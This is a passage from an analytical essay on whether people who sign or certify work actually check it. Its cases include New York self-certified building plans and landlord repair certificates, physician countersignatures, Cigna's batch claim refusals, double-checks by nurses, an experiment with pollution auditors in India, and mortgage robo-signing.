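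The evidence from the gas explosions has the opposite limitation. Investigators already knew that the plans omitted a sensing line, so they could easily imagine a careful engineer noticing the omission. They couldn't observe the same project with a seal and had no group of sealed gas projects to compare it with, so their conclusion depends on a plausible account of how the error would have come to light.

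### New York's self-certified plans

The best available numbers come from repeated audits in New York City. Since 1995, architects and engineers there have been able to certify that their own plans comply with the building code and zoning rules, instead of waiting for a city examiner to review them. The city's Department of Buildings then audits some of the plans. Because the signature replaces the examiner's review, the audits show how many faults remain after whatever checking the designer did. The results don't separate engineers from architects.

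The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) gives early figures on errors in certified applications. The comptroller is elected to oversee the city's finances. In fiscal 2001, designers certified 20,214 of the 57,172 applications for building permits, or 35%. The buildings department found errors in 59% of the certified applications it audited, and the comptroller's staff found errors in 67% of the 73 applications they reviewed.

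Architectural Record's *Should Architects Self-Certify Building Plans* gives a similar figure for 2006, when an audit found that 57% of self-certified plans for new buildings broke building codes. But another Architectural Record article reports that only 41% of 600 self-certified new-building permits audited that year led to notices that the city might revoke the permit.

These figures probably measure different degrees of fault, since a plan can break a rule without giving the city good reason to withdraw the permit. If both percentages describe the same 600 permits, which they may not, auditors found faults in about 342 and sent notices for 246, leaving 96 with faults they considered less serious. In 2007 the share that led to notices rose to 51%.

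The results reported in 2008 look even worse. Gothamist's *DOB Finds Many Problems with "Self-Certified" Plans* (2008) reported that the department had examined 662 plans from September 2007 to the end of January 2008 and raised objections to 556, or 84%. The Associated Press reported 727 out of 869, also 84%. The samples may overlap, so the second count may not independently confirm the first.

The 41% and 51% figures can't be compared directly with the 84% figure, so together they don't show that designers were rapidly becoming more careless. The first two count notices threatening a permit, while the third counts plans with any objection. The 2008 reports also concerned zoning, which the city had begun to examine more closely. Brownstoner's *DOB To Increase Scrutiny of Self-Cert Jobs* describes a pilot programme, launched in 2006, to review every self-certified new building and major alteration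 in several boroughs for zoning problems before the city issued a permit.

### How serious were the objections?

Zoning rules limit a building's height and floor space, among other things. A building that is a storey too tall may be safe, though its neighbours lose some light. One Brooklyn architect, Robert Scarano, got around height limits by labelling whole floors as mezzanines, according to Architectural Record. The city later stopped work on about 60 of his buildings over safety concerns, but the magazine notes that those concerns were not necessarily due to self-certification.

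Scarano's plans also show why an error rate doesn't measure unchecked work: an audit also counts errors by designers who knew what was in their drawings. A designer who mislabels a floor to make a building bigger may know exactly what is wrong with the drawing. Another may have checked honestly but read an ambiguous rule differently from the city.

The New York City Comptroller found in 2003 that examiners were supposed to report serious objections to the head of their borough office but had no formal guidelines for identifying them, so the same problem could count as serious in Queens and minor in the Bronx. The department had already audited 25 of the applications in the comptroller's sample and missed problems in 14 of them. Some of the true error rates may therefore have been higher than the department reported.

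New York City's *Mayor's Management Report* gives a later, more helpful definition, under which a revocation notice requires objections on substantive issues of zoning, life safety or accessibility for disabled people. The designer has 15 days to propose a correction. The definition excludes trivial paperwork problems but covers both a missing fire exit and an oversized upper floor, so a notice is evidence of a substantial fault but not necessarily of danger to anyone.

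The New York City Department of Buildings published these figures for fiscal 2018 to 2022. Each fiscal year ends on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Permitted jobs that designers certified | Certified jobs audited | Eligible audits leading to revocation notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 61.2% | 19.1% | 37.9% |
| 2019 | 58.1% | 13.4% | 41.1% |
| 2020 | 62.2% | 11.9% | 44.2% |
| 2021 | 58.0% | 7.8% | 28.8% |
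| 2022 | 56.1% | 1.6% | 45.3% |

The first three rows deserve the most weight because by 2022 the department was moving applications to a new computer system that could not yet record audits or manage the follow-up. According to The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole*, the 2022 notices came only from the limited range of projects still on the old system, such as demolitions. The department also expected fewer faults because the new system rejects applications with important sections left blank.

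A year later, the New York City Department of Buildings replaced the revocation figure with the share of audits that "failed". The new figures clearly count different things from the old ones. The department reported that 7.1% of audits failed in fiscal 2019, whereas 41.1% had led to notices that year under the old measure. The reported audit rates were also much higher, with 21.9% of certified jobs audited after approval in fiscal 2022 instead of 1.6%.

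The failure rate on the new measure fell to 2.3% in fiscal 2025, and the New York City Department of Buildings put it at 2.2% for July to October 2025. Better plans may explain the drop, and software that blocks incomplete forms could plausibly have helped. But in fiscal 2025 the department was still doing only zoning and special audits, with its regular programme audits on hold. Special audits can target particular kinds of job, so their failure rate can't be treated as that of a random sample.

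### The missing comparison

None of these audits had auditors compare self-certified plans with plans that city examiners had approved, without knowing which were which. Without that comparison, even a reliable error rate for self-certified plans would not show that self-certification produces worse plans.

Faults also seem common in other plans. In fiscal 2025 the city completed 153,551 first reviews of applications on its new system and 106,759 reviews of resubmitted plans, or about seven resubmissions for every ten first reviews. The share of plans with faults can't be read from this ratio, because designers may resubmit the same plan several times. The totals may also include some self-certified work. In a separate check of more than 1,200 plans for new and renovated buildings, nine in ten failed the city's energy code, according to Building Design + Construction's *Nine out of 10 New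 York City building plans fail energy code*. If a city examiner would have objected to 60% of the self-certified plans anyway, their designers may be no more careless than other designers. But a city examination gives designers a chance to fix the faults before construction starts.

Comparing raw error rates could also mislead if the two groups contain different kinds of projects. Designers may certify simple kitchen renovations themselves and send complicated towers to the city, which would make self-certification look better than it is. Designers who want to hide a forbidden extra floor would certify those projects themselves, which would make self-certification look worse than it is.

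City examiners can miss defects too. In citymeetings.nyc's *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans* (2024), a transcript of a council hearing, buildings officials discuss a defect that did not appear on the drawings. A full plan examination would not have caught it, because finding it required comparing the building with the plans on site. At the same hearing, an official said that the department now checks zoning on all new buildings and alterations before approving them. Designers still certify compliance with zoning rules as well.

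### Fewer audits than the rules required

For years, the New York City Department of Buildings' own rules required it to audit 20% of self-certified applications. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls* (2016) found that it was auditing just over half the required number. In April 2016 the department replaced the fixed share with a "representative" sample based on risk, before it had finished working out how to measure that risk. An earlier audit, under Comptroller John Liu, had found that the Brooklyn and Queens offices were not auditing a representative mix of applications and that the department was reporting inaccurate audit statistics. The published percentages therefore need some caution.

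Fewer audits also weaken a designer's reason to check. Suppose an unchecked plan has a 41% chance of getting a revocation notice if the city audits it, and an $800 check would remove 70% of that risk. At an audit rate of 20%, a notice would have to cost the designer about $14,000 in redrawing, delay and lost business for the check to pay for itself. At 1.6%, it would have to cost about $174,000. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and professional pride.

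Heavier penalties were uncommon. About half of the audited new-building permits drew notices in 2007, but Architectural Record reported that a city investigations unit referred seven cases of possible abuse to state officials that year. In 2022 at least 23 architects and engineers gave up the right to certify their own plans after the department accused them of breaking the programme's rules, according to The Real Deal. Losing that right is inconvenient, but much less serious than losing a licence.

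## Do physicians check what they countersign?

Every day, physicians countersign work that they first see when it is finished. Engineers are not allowed to seal drawings under those conditions. A senior physician may sign a trainee's note after the patient has gone home, and an insurer's physician may sign a refusal to pay for the care of a patient he has never met. The meaning of these signatures depends on the document.

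| Document | What the physician states by signing | Who requires the signature | What can follow if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainee's note | She took part in the patient's care | Medicare, before it pays her for the visit | Loss of the payment, and penalties for a false claim |
| An order given by telephone | She gave this order | Hospitals, under federal and state rules | A citation for the hospital if nobody signs |
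| A chart by a physician assistant or nurse practitioner | Anything from "I agree with this care" to "I have opened this chart" | Some states, hospitals and employers | A malpractice suit against her |
| An insurer's refusal to pay | A physician judged the treatment medically unnecessary | Insurance law in many states | Action against the insurer by regulators or patients |

Telephone orders are the simplest case. A nurse calls the physician, who names a drug and a dose, and the nurse writes them down. Federal hospital rules require the physician, or a colleague responsible for the patient, to sign the order promptly afterwards. If the nurse heard "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the patient has probably had the wrong dose before anyone signs. Hospitals therefore have the nurse read the order back during the call, while there is still time to correct it. The later signature mainly shows who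 gave the order. Medicare may cite a hospital whose charts lack required signatures, but ICD10monitor's *A Signature Argument* explains that this doesn't oblige the physician to refund her fee.

### Medicare's teaching-physician rule

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, already helps hospitals pay for residents, who are physicians in specialist training. If a senior physician also bills for a patient whom a resident treated, Medicare requires evidence that she did some of the work. She must have performed the service herself or been present for its key parts, and she must have helped manage the patient.

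The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, once listed countersignatures that it would not accept. The list, in *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), included "Seen and agree", "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree" and a signature alone. These entries did not show whether the senior physician had been present, evaluated the patient or had anything to do with the plan.

In one entry that CMS accepted, the physician writes that she saw and evaluated the patient and agrees with the resident, except that the patient's legs are now weaker, so she is ordering a scan. It would be hard to write that without examining the patient. But CMS also accepted a plain statement that the physician saw the patient with the resident and agreed with his findings and plan. That is only slightly longer than "Seen and agree", though it makes her say who saw the patient. If she wasn't there,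 she knows it is false, much as a finance chief knows whether she evaluated her company's controls.

A physician can also insert a stock sentence with a keystroke. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) allows this unless both the physician and the resident use only stock text. UBMD, a physicians' group in Buffalo, gives its members such a sentence in its own *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2025). Members must add something specific to each patient, and an electronic signature alone isn't enough.

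CMS has since relaxed its rule. *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) dropped the list of unacceptable phrases and no longer required the senior physician to describe her part personally. The record must still show that she was present and took part, but residents or nurses can now write this down, and she can complete the record by signing and dating their notes. Those notes may be better or worse evidence than her own account, because a nurse is a more independent witness than the physician, but a resident who depends on her for a reference is no more independent than she is.

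*Medicare Medical Records*, guidance from the Medicare contractor CSSC Operations, lists "Signed but not read" as unacceptable on a record but allows "Accepted by" with the physician's name. The rejected wording is more informative. A hospital could satisfy the contractor by reprogramming its software to omit the rejected wording, even if nobody read more notes.

When a physician bills for work involving a resident, a code on the claim certifies that she met the teaching rule. She can be liable for a false claim even without actual knowledge that it was false, because the False Claims Act, the federal law against cheating government programmes, defines "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. She therefore can't safely sign a stack of claims without considering which patients she saw. But the certification concerns her presence, so Medicare will pay her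 even if she was present and missed the diagnosis.

Some clinics work under an exception that leaves more time for checking. Residents there can see patients with simpler problems alone, and the senior physician can still bill for the visits. To do so, she must supervise no more than four residents at once, have no other duties at the time, and review each case during the visit or immediately after it. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contains these limits.

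### Charts that supervisors have no time to read

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners have advanced training and diagnose and treat patients, often without a physician in the room. In some places a physician must co-sign their charts. *Chart Cosignature*, a 2019 paper from the physician assistants' professional association (AAPA), reported that most states did not require this and that a few required it for a small share of charts, typically 10%.

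The association argues that a fixed rule takes physicians away from patients and that each practice should decide which charts to review, since a new assistant might need more review than an experienced one and an assistant with a difficult case can ask for help. The association represents the people whose work these rules restrict, so it has an interest in ending them. But physicians make the same complaint about time. In KevinMD's *The risks of co-signing PA and NP charts* (2018), an emergency physician wrote that he and his assistants were working as fast as they could, which made evaluating a chart thoroughly "next to impossible". His department sometimes audited a sample of charts each month, which he thought useful but very incomplete.

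The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) takes the opposite position on supervision. Under its *Guidelines Regarding the Role of Physician Assistants and Nurse Practitioners*, a physician does not supervise adequately by reading charts afterwards, or by being available while the assistant treats a patient but not discussing the case. The college has an interest too, since its members would be the supervisors. Neither organisation regards the late signature as much of a safeguard, but the assistants' association would let practices drop it, whereas the college wants a physician involved while the patient is still in the department.

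Physicians who sign can be sued. Summer Ghaith and Rachel Lindor of the Mayo Clinic studied 144 malpractice cases from 1985 to 2020 that involved physician assistants or nurse practitioners, as the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck reports. Plaintiffs named the supervising physician in 96 of them. The supervisor had seen the patient in only five cases and had heard about the patient in another 17. About a quarter of the 144 cases ended with a finding of negligence against the supervisor, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement. These figures come only from lawsuits, so they don't measure the risk of signing any one chart.

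In one case, an assistant thought a patient's leg pain came from a skin infection and discussed it with the supervising physician, who didn't examine the patient. The real cause was a blocked artery. The patient came back that night in septic shock, and the lawsuit ended in a $5 million verdict against the assistant and the physician.

Lawsuits over a physician assistant's work usually include the supervisor anyway. Among 54,772 closed claims in *A description of medical malpractice claims involving advanced practice providers* (2020), only 26 named physician assistants without also naming a physician or an advanced practice nurse. Signing can still make the supervisor's position worse. Relias Media's *Claims Involving Physician Assistant Care Continue* warns that emergency physicians often sign a statement agreeing with an assistant's care without reviewing it closely, then have to defend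 the chart in court. *Poor Communication with Physician Assistants Resulted in These Successful Lawsuits*, also from Relias Media, describes a lawsuit that included a supervisor who had signed only after the assistant sent home a patient with an infected knee. The article advises supervisors to date their signatures, because an undated signature suggests that they were supervising at the time.

Melanie Heniff, an emergency physician and lawyer whom Kusterbeck interviewed, suggests that physicians who must sign for patients they never saw write, "Chart reviewed and signed as required. I did not see the patient." This note protects the signer and warns the next physician that only one person has examined the patient, but it would be more useful if physicians always reviewed the chart before signing.

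### Does countersigning catch errors?

The obvious test would be to use charts to count the mistakes that reached patients before and after a state dropped its co-signature rule, but there doesn't seem to be a good study of this kind. Researchers have instead compared malpractice payments under stricter and looser state laws.

*Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates Related to State Practice Laws* (2023), led by researchers affiliated with the physician assistants' association, compared ten years of malpractice payments in states with permissive and restrictive rules for physician assistants. According to PatientEngagementHIT's *Does Broad PA Scope of Practice Impact Patient Safety & Malpractice?*, it found no sign that permissive rules harmed patients. Markowitz and Smith's *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (2023) examined states that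 let nurse practitioners work without physicians' oversight and also found no evidence of harm in malpractice payments or disciplinary reports.

Two independent groups of researchers reached similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither study isolates the effect of the co-signature because these laws also cover matters such as prescribing and how closely a physician must supervise. Most medical errors never lead to a payment, and the law also changes whom patients can sue. A physician is more likely to be liable for a nurse practitioner's mistake in a state that requires supervision, according to *Higher Premiums and Payouts Possible for EPs with Restrictive Scope-of-Practice Laws*. If the state drops the requirement, payments by physicians could fall even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

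Electronic records provide more direct evidence because they log who opened a note and when. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) used such logs to measure who signed and read hospital notes, and when. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) examined 9,775 follow-up visits at an eye clinic and found that ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit, and an average of 2.6% of the notes available.

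The eye study concerns physicians reading about their own patients, which is different from approving a colleague's note. One recent note may also have contained all they needed. But the same logs could show how long a resident's note was open before the senior physician signed it. A hospital could then compare quick and slow signers on notes with known errors. No good study appears to have done this. Even then, an open note is only weak evidence of reading, since the physician may have been doing something else.

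Radiology comes closest to testing whether physicians check what they countersign, because a senior radiologist can look at the same scan as the trainee. The 2011 CMS manual required the senior radiologist to state that he had reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and it ruled out payment for a countersignature alone. Many hospitals have compared trainees' overnight readings with the final reports, and they usually found serious disagreements in a few per cent of cases or fewer. So a real second reading catches some mistakes. It is harder to tell how many it misses, because the senior radiologist often has the trainee's report in front of him. When he agrees, he may have reached the same conclusion himself or seen what the report led him to expect.

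### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have studied a similar problem much more thoroughly in medication checks. In many children's wards, two nurses must check a drug before one of them gives it, and both sign. Suppose a 12 kg child needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. The right dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml, but the first nurse mistakenly draws up 15 ml.

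If a nurse has drawn up 15 ml of a drug instead of 7.5 ml, a second nurse doing an independent check works out the dose herself and sees the mistake. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Fifteen mils, all right?" The second nurse then has an answer in mind before she starts, and it came from someone she trusts. She may only compare the syringe with that number, which it matches, and miss the mistake.

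A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a nurse working independently would miss 10% of her colleague's errors. If priming leads her to accept the answer without working it out 80% of the time, the share she misses is:

0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82

With these invented figures, she misses 82% of the errors instead of 10%, although the chart has two signatures either way. Even an independent check fails if both nurses start from the same wrong prescription.

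In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on the wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for only 1%, or 36 doses. Double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error than the rest (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

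That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, partly because the nurses skipped or cut short the check for only 231 of these doses, leaving a small comparison group. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence helps. The clearest finding is that a rule requiring two people to check almost never produced two separate checks.

For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and did so about a quarter of the time. The doses they double-checked had significantly fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure of a calculation probably gets a more attentive check than one who needs a second signature many times a shift. Alternatively, nurses who ask for more checks may be more careful and make fewer mistakes anyway.

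Systematic reviews have found little firm evidence on whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) found only one randomised trial on real wards, in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand medicines. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

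A physician who countersigns a resident's note or approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient is in a similar position to the second nurse. The note gives the diagnosis along with the findings that support it. Omissions are hard to spot, as they are in finished drawings. For example, the resident may never have asked about a recent trip abroad.

But a second opinion can help even when it isn't independent. In a trial described in ACEP Now's *Cross-Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events*, emergency physicians met a colleague three times a day and took turns describing their current patients and asking for comments. Harmful events affected 54 of 840 patients during periods with these meetings, compared with 90 of 840 during ordinary care, or about one fewer patient harmed for every 23.

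Each colleague heard the treating physician's version first, so these checks were primed too. Unlike with a countersignature, the patient was still in the department, and the treating physician had to explain the case to someone who could ask questions. The researchers, quoted in AJMC's *Physician Crosschecking Reduces Adverse Events in Emergency Departments*, thought that a colleague's "fresh eye" helped and that presenting a case may have made physicians reconsider their own diagnosis. If so, part of the benefit came from treating physicians rechecking their own work.

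### Cigna's batch refusals

The most extreme known case of medical rubber-stamping involved refusals to pay insurance claims. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it would cover for each illness, and an algorithm flagged claims that didn't match it. The company's physicians, called medical directors, then signed the refusals in batches.

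Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 physicians working full time for those two months. One medical director refused about 121,000 claims in that period. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told reporters, and said it took ten seconds to do 50.

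Cigna had a strong financial reason to avoid a real check. Having a nurse and a physician review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on physicians signing without opening the file.

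The signers also had little reason to check the cases. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna physician upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

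Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let physicians reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews followed treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But Alan Muney, the physician whose team created the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

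Muney may be right about many of them. The 1.2-second average shows that physicians weren't reading files, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and a simple list could decide most routine claims correctly. An algorithm that uses only billing codes will fail when the reason for a test appears elsewhere in the record, which a physician's review is supposed to catch. With so few appeals expected, Cigna would seldom have learned of such mistakes.

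Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). At the end of March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them and the suit to continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). After Cigna submitted a statement from one of its physicians, the judge also found that three plaintiffs had no standing to challenge PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

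Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that the case should proceed as a class action for patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

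Some states have since tightened their rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 more directly targets batch signing. It requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws like these generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

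Many states already required a physician's review when Cigna was using PxDx, and Cigna's refusal letters carried physicians' signatures. Van Terheyden suspected from the vague wording of his letter that nobody had taken much care, but he couldn't prove it. The evidence came from Cigna's internal records, which showed how many claims each physician had handled and how quickly. A regulator enforcing the new laws would need the same kind of records, preferably with a log of which files each physician opened before signing.

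## Does re-inspecting certified work make certifiers more truthful?

A log of opened files can show whether a physician looked at a claim, but not whether his decision was right. Finding that out requires a back-check, an independent second inspection of the certified work. If the formula for when a check is worthwhile holds, signers should also be more careful when they expect a back-check.

### New York's repair certificates

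New York City's housing inspectors re-inspect certified repairs on a very large scale. Suppose an inspector finds an apartment door that doesn't swing shut by itself, as it should to hold back a fire. The city sends the landlord a notice giving him 14 days to fix it. He or his managing agent then signs a certificate saying the door now works, and the city writes to the tenant, who can dispute this. Unless an inspector returns within 70 days and finds the door still broken, the city normally treats it as repaired and closes the case, even if the certificate was false.

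The figures come from the New York City Department of Housing Preservation and Development's *Report to City Council*, which covers "immediately hazardous" defects, the most serious class. The law requires the department to re-inspect at least 15% of the certificates for these defects. In 2025 it tried to re-inspect 63%, and its inspectors got in and checked the repair in 55,754 cases. They found 17,811 of those certificates false, or 32%, the same as the average over the past five years.

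"False" here means the defect was still there, which doesn't prove the landlord lied. He may have believed a caretaker who told him the door was fixed, or the repair may have failed a week later.

| Year | Certificates received | Re-inspections completed | Share found false | Penalties collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79,831 | 15,602 (20%) | 30% | $85,130 |
| 2023 | 103,672 | 50,803 (49%) | 34% | $58,125 |
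| 2024 | 128,815 | 66,505 (52%) | 33% | $43,750 |
| 2025 | 117,574 | 55,754 (47%) | 32% | $60,100 |

The share of certificates that inspectors checked more than doubled after 2022, yet the landlords' certificates they checked were no more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the mix of inspections also changed. For example, since January 2023 inspectors have had to attempt a visit for every certified self-closing door. If the smaller sample from 2022 happened to contain more reliable certificates, the figures could hide a small improvement by landlords, but a large one would probably still have shown up.

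The small amount collected in penalties may explain why landlords did not respond. The law sets a fine of $500 to $1,000 for each false certificate of this class, so the 17,811 found in 2025 could have cost landlords at least $8.9 million. The department began 23 cases and collected $60,100, or about $3.40 per false certificate.

Suppose repairing the door costs $150. If the city always imposed the minimum fine, a landlord who falsely certified the repair would face a 47% chance of losing $500. His expected loss would be $235, so repairing the door would be cheaper. At $3.40 for each false certification caught, his expected loss is about $1.60, and it would rise only to $3.40 even if inspectors saw every repair in the city. When they catch him, the violation stays open, as it would have if he had never filed the certificate.

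The re-inspections still help tenants directly, because when an inspector finds a false certificate, a real defect stays on record. But this benefit comes from the inspector's check, and the landlord's signature adds little.

### Which repairs do landlords falsely certify?

The error rate varies enormously with the type of defect.

| Defect | Certificates found false | Rule on re-inspection |
|---|---|---|
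| Lead paint | 2% | The case cannot close without a completed one |
| Heat and hot water | 13% | At the department's discretion |
| Mould | 14% | The case cannot close without a completed one |
| Self-closing doors | 30% | Inspectors must attempt one |
| Window guards | 31% | At the department's discretion |
| Access to the heating system, and notices about it | 42% | At the department's discretion |
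| Pests | 50% | At the department's discretion |

Lead paint and mould have low rates, and they are the two defects for which a landlord gains nothing by lying in the hope that no inspector comes. Inspectors must also try to check self-closing doors, but if nobody lets them in, the case can still close after 70 days. Doors are therefore weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Landlords can certify most repairs online, but for lead paint and mould they must file a paper form with a notarised signature, and the extra formality may discourage some false certificates. Heat and hot water have a low rate even though re-inspection isn't guaranteed, perhaps because tenants notice at once when either fails. With pests, a landlord can pay for a proper treatment and certify it honestly, but mice may return before the inspector arrives. Leaving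 pests out lowers the overall rate only to about 28%, so they don't explain most of the problem.

### The hundred worst buildings

In January 2025 the city began a watchlist of the 100 buildings with the most false certificates the year before. Inspectors re-inspected, or tried twice to re-inspect, more than 97% of the certificates from these buildings, including those for a less serious class of defect. The list does not cover pests.

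The share of these buildings' certificates that inspectors found false rose from 27% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, but the rise may reflect more inspecting. The 2024 percentage appears to count every certificate the landlords filed, including those that nobody re-inspected. The buildings averaged 54 false certificates each that year, or about 5,400 in all, which is 27% of the 19,690 certificates filed. If inspectors had visited only two thirds of those repairs, about 41% of the certificates they checked would have been false. Landlords may therefore have become no less truthful in 2025, or even slightly more so.

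The New York City Department of Housing Preservation and Development credits the watchlist with a 10% fall in the share of certificates that were false between the first five months of 2025 and the next five. This is only mildly encouraging, because the department had no comparison group of similar buildings off the list, and buildings chosen for an unusually bad year tend to do better afterwards anyway. The department also says that the number of certificates from these buildings fell by 31%, but by its own counts the number rose from 19,690 to 20,317. Forty-four of the 100 buildings did badly enough to go on the list again in 2026.

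### An experiment with pollution auditors

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on whether back-checks can change what people certify. Heavily polluting factories there must have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure what comes out of their chimneys and drains, and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too much pollution may lose the client.

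Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. They chose the 233 plants at random and left the other 240 under the old system. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
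- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely his readings matched the engineers', ranging from about $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

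Under the old system, plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Doing the audit properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

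The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%, leaving a gap of around five percentage points between the auditors' pass rate and the engineers'. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. These firms were more truthful when the researchers changed who paid them and who checked their work, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

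About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if their readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

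That makes sense given how the regulator behaved. Over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit were orders to cut off the power or warnings of closure, compared with fewer than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to spend money on filters.

### Which part of the package worked?

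The experiment can't isolate the effect of back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing better audits, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe.

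There is tentative evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no similar rise at the others. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently back-checked one of their other clients, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be checked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain these results.

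In the first year, auditors under the new system already reported more pollution, although the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccurate readings. Back-checks may not need a fixed fine if signers expect to lose future work over bad results. Auditors in Gujarat could reasonably expect this, since the regulator could withdraw their licences.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have got to know the engineers who checked their work and colluded with them.

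### Robo-signing

American mortgage companies show what can happen when people sign huge numbers of documents and nobody checks them. In some states a lender must go to court to take the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. An employee typically swears in an affidavit that she has personal knowledge of the account and that the borrower owes a stated amount. If the borrower doesn't contest the facts, a judge can decide the case from the documents without a trial.

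In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, noticed that Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage had signed several documents in the case. Cox questioned him under oath, as the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer* recounts. Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. Neither he nor his team verified the documents' contents. At 10,000 documents in a 160-hour month, he had less than a minute for each.

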